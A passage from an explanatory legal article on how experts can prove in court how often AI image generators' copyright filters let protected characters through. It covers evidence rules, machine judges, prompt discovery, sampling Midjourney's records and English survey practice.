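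The standard of proof wasn't new. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts and lawyers had been treating the conditions as questions of weight. In other words, the jury would hear the opinion and decide how far to trust it. Under the amended text, a studio whose expert never measured the machine judge's error rate can't simply reply that the company may raise the problem in cross-examination.

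Under this standard, an expert has to show that the method used to estimate a leak rate is probably sound, but doesn't have to prove that the rate is exactly 6.6%.

Courts usually assess reliability using factors from the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). The factors are a guide, and courts can weigh them differently in different cases. The tester can keep records relevant to each factor.

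| Daubert factor | Record to keep | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the method, and has | Log of every request, refusal and image, with dates and settings | Whether the counts match the outputs |
| Peer review and publication | Results of a replication by a separate team, and published sources for the method | Whether other people get a similar rate |
| Known or potential error rate | The machine judge's sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled images from this test | How far its mistakes could move the result |
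| Standards that control the work | Written protocol and target sheets, dated before the first request | Whether the tester followed the plan |
| General acceptance among specialists | The recognition threshold and the reasons for it, dated before the main run | Whether anyone chose the threshold to suit the result |

A replication may be more useful to the court than peer review, because a journal's reviewers rarely rerun a test.

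General acceptance is the hardest factor to satisfy. Specialists accept control groups and exact binomial intervals, but they have not agreed on a recognition threshold. An expert can say so, show that the separate parts of the method are standard, and give the failure rates at several thresholds.

The dates on the protocol and the threshold also need proof. One way to provide it is to give the other side, or a neutral third party, a hash of each file before testing starts. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone later changes the file.

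### Machine verdicts without an expert

Rule 702 already covers a machine judge when a testifying expert relies on its verdicts. It is less clear what happens if a party offers the verdicts without an expert. For example, a studio employee might upload 500 images to a recognition service, print the scores and bring them to court without knowing how the service works. Furman describes the same problem with facial recognition, where a witness may have merely "pressed the button".

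In response, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the four conditions of Rule 702 to such output. The committee gives the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art to determine their similarity. Law360's example, a digital analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar, is even closer to a filter test.

The committee published the proposal in August 2025. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 was already sufficient and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already offering AI output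 without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to study the rule further rather than advance it. It also prepared a new draft, which covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. Under this draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

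The committee next consulted technology specialists. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, wrote in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the committee had scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed at all. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. As of early December, Rule 707 is a draft that binds no court.

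A court could still use the draft as a list of questions to ask under Rule 702. Under the committee's note, courts should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

These questions would expose several weaknesses in machine judges. The CopyCat study's check of GPT-4V is weak evidence of how accurately a different judge would label images that have passed a 2026 filter, and nobody can reproduce the verdicts of a hosted model that its developer has since replaced. An expert also can't fully explain why a vision-language model labeled a sketch as Mickey. The note allows for that if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate.

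A picture of Darth Vader that a party offers to show what a generator produced is not an opinion, so neither Rule 702 nor the draft Rule 707 seems to apply to it. But the party still has to show that the system produced the picture in response to the stated request. Brinsa lists signs of fabrication that the committee's reporter has proposed for a separate draft rule on deepfakes, including missing metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. The tester should therefore save the original files with their metadata and job numbers, because screenshots are much easier to challenge.

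### Likely attacks and replies

The opposing lawyer will probably start with how the tester chose the requests. Five requests that produced Mario prove that the system can produce him, but not how often it does. If the expert gives a rate, they can answer a charge of hand-picking with the full log, including every request that failed to produce him, and a separate rate for each request type. A company that fills its test with vague requests is open to the same charge, and the unfiltered baseline shows how often those requests produce the character without the filter.

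Courts often let juries hear imperfect surveys, but a court can later set aside the verdict because the survey was leading. In Black & Decker v. Positec, a dispute over the yellow and black colours of power tools, a jury in Illinois awarded Black & Decker about $54 million in 2015. Two years later the court ordered a new trial because of flaws in Black & Decker's survey. Open questions and a close control image make a character survey easier to defend. A second survey expert can also look for flaws in the questionnaire before the main run, which costs far less than a second trial.

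Machine judges are a third point of attack, and jurors may already distrust them. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes how an expert's use of ChatGPT to help create a report backfired in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in September 2026. The usual reply is to present the machine judge's error rates and the result corrected for them.

The expert has a stronger reply if people labelled separate random samples of the images that the machine judge flagged and those it didn't. The machine then only sorts the images into two groups, and every "yes" in the calculation comes from people. A less accurate machine would widen the interval but wouldn't bias the estimate, so the expert can concede that the machine makes mistakes without giving up the result.

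The company may also argue that it has changed the system since the test. Whether that matters depends on what the court is deciding. For a claim about images that users received in March, the March system is the right one to test. For an injunction, the court will want to know how the filter works now, so the expert should send the same requests again shortly before the hearing, along with some new ones. A company that says it has fixed the problem can offer the same comparison, and only it can still run the old version. Rights holders should ask early in the case for the company to preserve that version, since OpenAI's retirement of DALL·E 3 shows how soon a version can become unavailable.

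### What recognition can prove in a copyright case

Even a well-run recognition survey is of limited use in a copyright case. In the Ninth Circuit, experts can testify on the extrinsic test, but the jury applies the intrinsic test itself. An expert can point out which features on the target sheet appear in an image and which of them come from older works that anyone may use, but should not tell the jury that the image infringes.

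Courts in New York generally ask whether an ordinary observer would find the works substantially similar, and they seldom allow expert opinion on that question outside technical subjects such as software. In Warner Bros. v. American Broadcasting Companies (1983), the federal appeals court there considered whether the hero of a television comedy, *The Greatest American Hero*, copied Superman. It decided that a character can remind people of another without being substantially similar to it. On that reasoning, 50 points of net recognition would not show that a sketch of Mickey infringes.

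The survey can still help with other questions. It can show that an image depicts the character, which a company may dispute for borderline outputs. If an injunction or a contract requires a working filter, the leak rate is direct evidence of whether the company has complied. In a trademark claim, recognition of the character gives some background, but the survey would also need questions about who made or approved the picture.

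An expert should call the rate a "leak rate" because that describes what the test measured. The Munich Re researchers' term, "infringement rate," would give the other side an easy reason to object in court because it states a legal conclusion that the method can't support.

### Who has to disclose test requests

Before suing, lawyers usually try many requests and put the most striking images in the complaint. The company then wants to see the attempts that failed. American courts have mostly refused to order their disclosure, because the work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

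The leading case is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which authors attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint. OpenAI asked for all their prompts and outputs, including those that didn't support their claims (Akin, *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, 2026). It also asked for their account settings and called the results in the complaint "cherry-picked" (Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock). A magistrate judge found that the authors had waived work-product protection. In August 2024 the district judge disagreed, holding that the lawyers' prompts and tests revealed the lawyers' opinions and that using some results in the complaint did not waive protection for the rest (Law360, *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery*, 2024). The court in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* cited *Tremblay* when it rejected a similar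 request.

On June 15, 2026, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin took the same approach in the studios' case against Midjourney. The studios had agreed to hand over the prompts behind the images in their complaints and the other images Midjourney generated at the same time. They could withhold the unused prompts and outputs. Midjourney argued that the studios had already disclosed the prompts by typing them into its service, whose terms make prompts public by default. Judge Richlin decided that this didn't waive the protection, but noted that Midjourney could search its own records for what the studios had typed.

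Midjourney also argued that the studios could exaggerate the problem by showing only their successes. Judge Richlin answered that their trial prompts were "infinitesimal" beside the tens of millions of subscriber prompts at issue. That is a good answer for calculating damages, but it doesn't help a court determine how well the filter works. The complaint would look the same whether Darth Vader appeared in ten requests out of ten, in which case the filter is weak, or in ten out of 5,000, in which case it may be fairly strong.

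Tushnet makes a related criticism in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). The ruling concerned prompts and not the quality of Midjourney's safeguards, but Tushnet thinks it will be harder to find out how difficult it was to obtain an infringing image as a result. One solution Tushnet suggests is to shift the burden, so that if a company shows it tried to prevent such images, the rights holder would have to do more to prove that the safeguards failed. A filter test with a complete log would be a natural way to prove this, and it wouldn't require the lawyers to reveal their early attempts.

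Midjourney has asked District Judge John Kronstadt to overturn parts of the June order. At a hearing, the judge questioned the limits on evidence about the studios' own AI development, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

Experts get much less protection from disclosure than lawyers. Twigger says in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, a podcast for litigators, that an expert's prompts are generally open to the other side. Federal procedure also requires a testifying expert's report to disclose the facts or data the expert considered. In one case Twigger mentions, the court held that the parties' agreement to protect experts' "notes" didn't cover an expert's AI prompts.

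The expert should write the requests from the target sheet, without seeing what the lawyers tried. An expert who starts from the lawyers' successful prompts may have to disclose them, and the other side can argue that the test was biased.

### Access to the system

An expert needs to run the system with its filter off to measure the filter's miss rate, and the company may object to the plaintiffs' choice of expert. In a copyright case against several AI companies, the plaintiffs chose Ben Zhao, a computer scientist known for tools that disrupt the training of image generators. A magistrate judge refused to let him see the companies' source code and training data, according to the companies' brief, *Defendants opposition to Dr Ben Zhao* (2025). The court found that Zhao's work against their technology created a conflict, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown he was uniquely qualified.

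A researcher who specializes in getting past filters could face the same objection. The parties could avoid it by having a neutral engineer run the expert's requests with the filter on and off, so that the expert receives the images but never has access to the system.

### Sampling Midjourney's own records

A company's records can show how often ordinary users receive the character, which no outside test can measure. In August 2026, the court in the Midjourney case approved two agreements on how to sample the company's records. Midjourney stores each request and its results as a "job". The parties agreed on a list of keywords for each character or group of characters, and Midjourney must produce a random sample of 385 matching jobs for each list. One agreement covers public jobs, and the other covers jobs that subscribers made in a private mode.

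The number comes from the usual formula for a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. It assumes a true share of 50%, which gives the widest margin:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, rounded up to 385

Twigger highlights that the agreements let the studios check the draw. Midjourney hashes each job's identification number, sorts the jobs by hash and hands over the 385 with the lowest hashes. The order is effectively random because nobody can predict a hash, but anyone can repeat the calculation. Midjourney also has to list every matching job with its hash, which reveals the total number of matching jobs, and a responsible employee has to certify that the company followed the method.

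A tester can choose images for human labelling in the same way. The identification numbers have to come from the tested system or exist before the run, since a tester who could renumber the images might keep doing so until the sample looked favourable.

The agreements also treat whether an image depicts a character separately from whether it infringes. Experts may use the samples to estimate how many prompts produced images depicting a character, and neither side may argue that the samples are unrepresentative. Midjourney can still dispute that any of those images infringe.

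As Twigger warns, 385 jobs are too few to measure something rare. If 270 of them show the character, the share is about 70%, give or take 5 points. If only 4 do, the share is about 1%, but the exact interval runs from 0.3% to 2.6%. Across 10 million jobs, that could mean from about 30,000 to 260,000 images.

The keyword search is the bigger problem for measuring a filter, because it misses any request that describes C-3PO without using a listed word, even if Midjourney drew him perfectly. Unless the lists include general words such as "golden robot", the samples will contain mostly direct requests. An expert could add a separate test of indirect requests.

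The records also include Midjourney's moderation flags, so the studios can see which jobs its systems acted on. They can use the flags to calculate a refusal rate for real traffic, but not a miss rate.

### Surveys in English courts

In England, a party in a trademark case needs the court's permission before it can rely on a survey. The Court of Appeal tightened this practice in 2012 in Interflora v Marks & Spencer. Interflora, a flower delivery network, objected when Marks & Spencer paid Google to show its flower advertisements to people who searched for "interflora". Interflora wanted to call witnesses it had found through surveys, and the court refused.

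Under the Interflora ruling, a party may run a small pilot survey without permission but may have to bear the cost. To run a full survey, it has to show the court the pilot results and an estimate of the full survey's cost. The court should allow the full survey only if the evidence is likely to be of real value and that value justifies the expense. English trademark cases have no jury, and judges often feel able to decide for themselves how an ordinary consumer would react to everyday goods.

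An American expert can run the full recognition survey and argue about it afterwards, but an expert in England should first test the pencil sketch and its control on a few dozen people, then ask the court for permission to run the full survey. The application will be strongest for a character known mainly to a particular group, such as players of one video game, because a judge is less able to guess whether that group would recognize it.

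English courts also expect much more disclosure than American courts. Under guidelines from the 1980s case Imperial Group v Philip Morris, a party that relies on a survey has to disclose every survey it ran, the number of participants, all their answers and the instructions to interviewers. If a studio ran three surveys of the same sketch and liked only the last, it would have to disclose all three, whereas in an American case the work-product doctrine might protect the first two.
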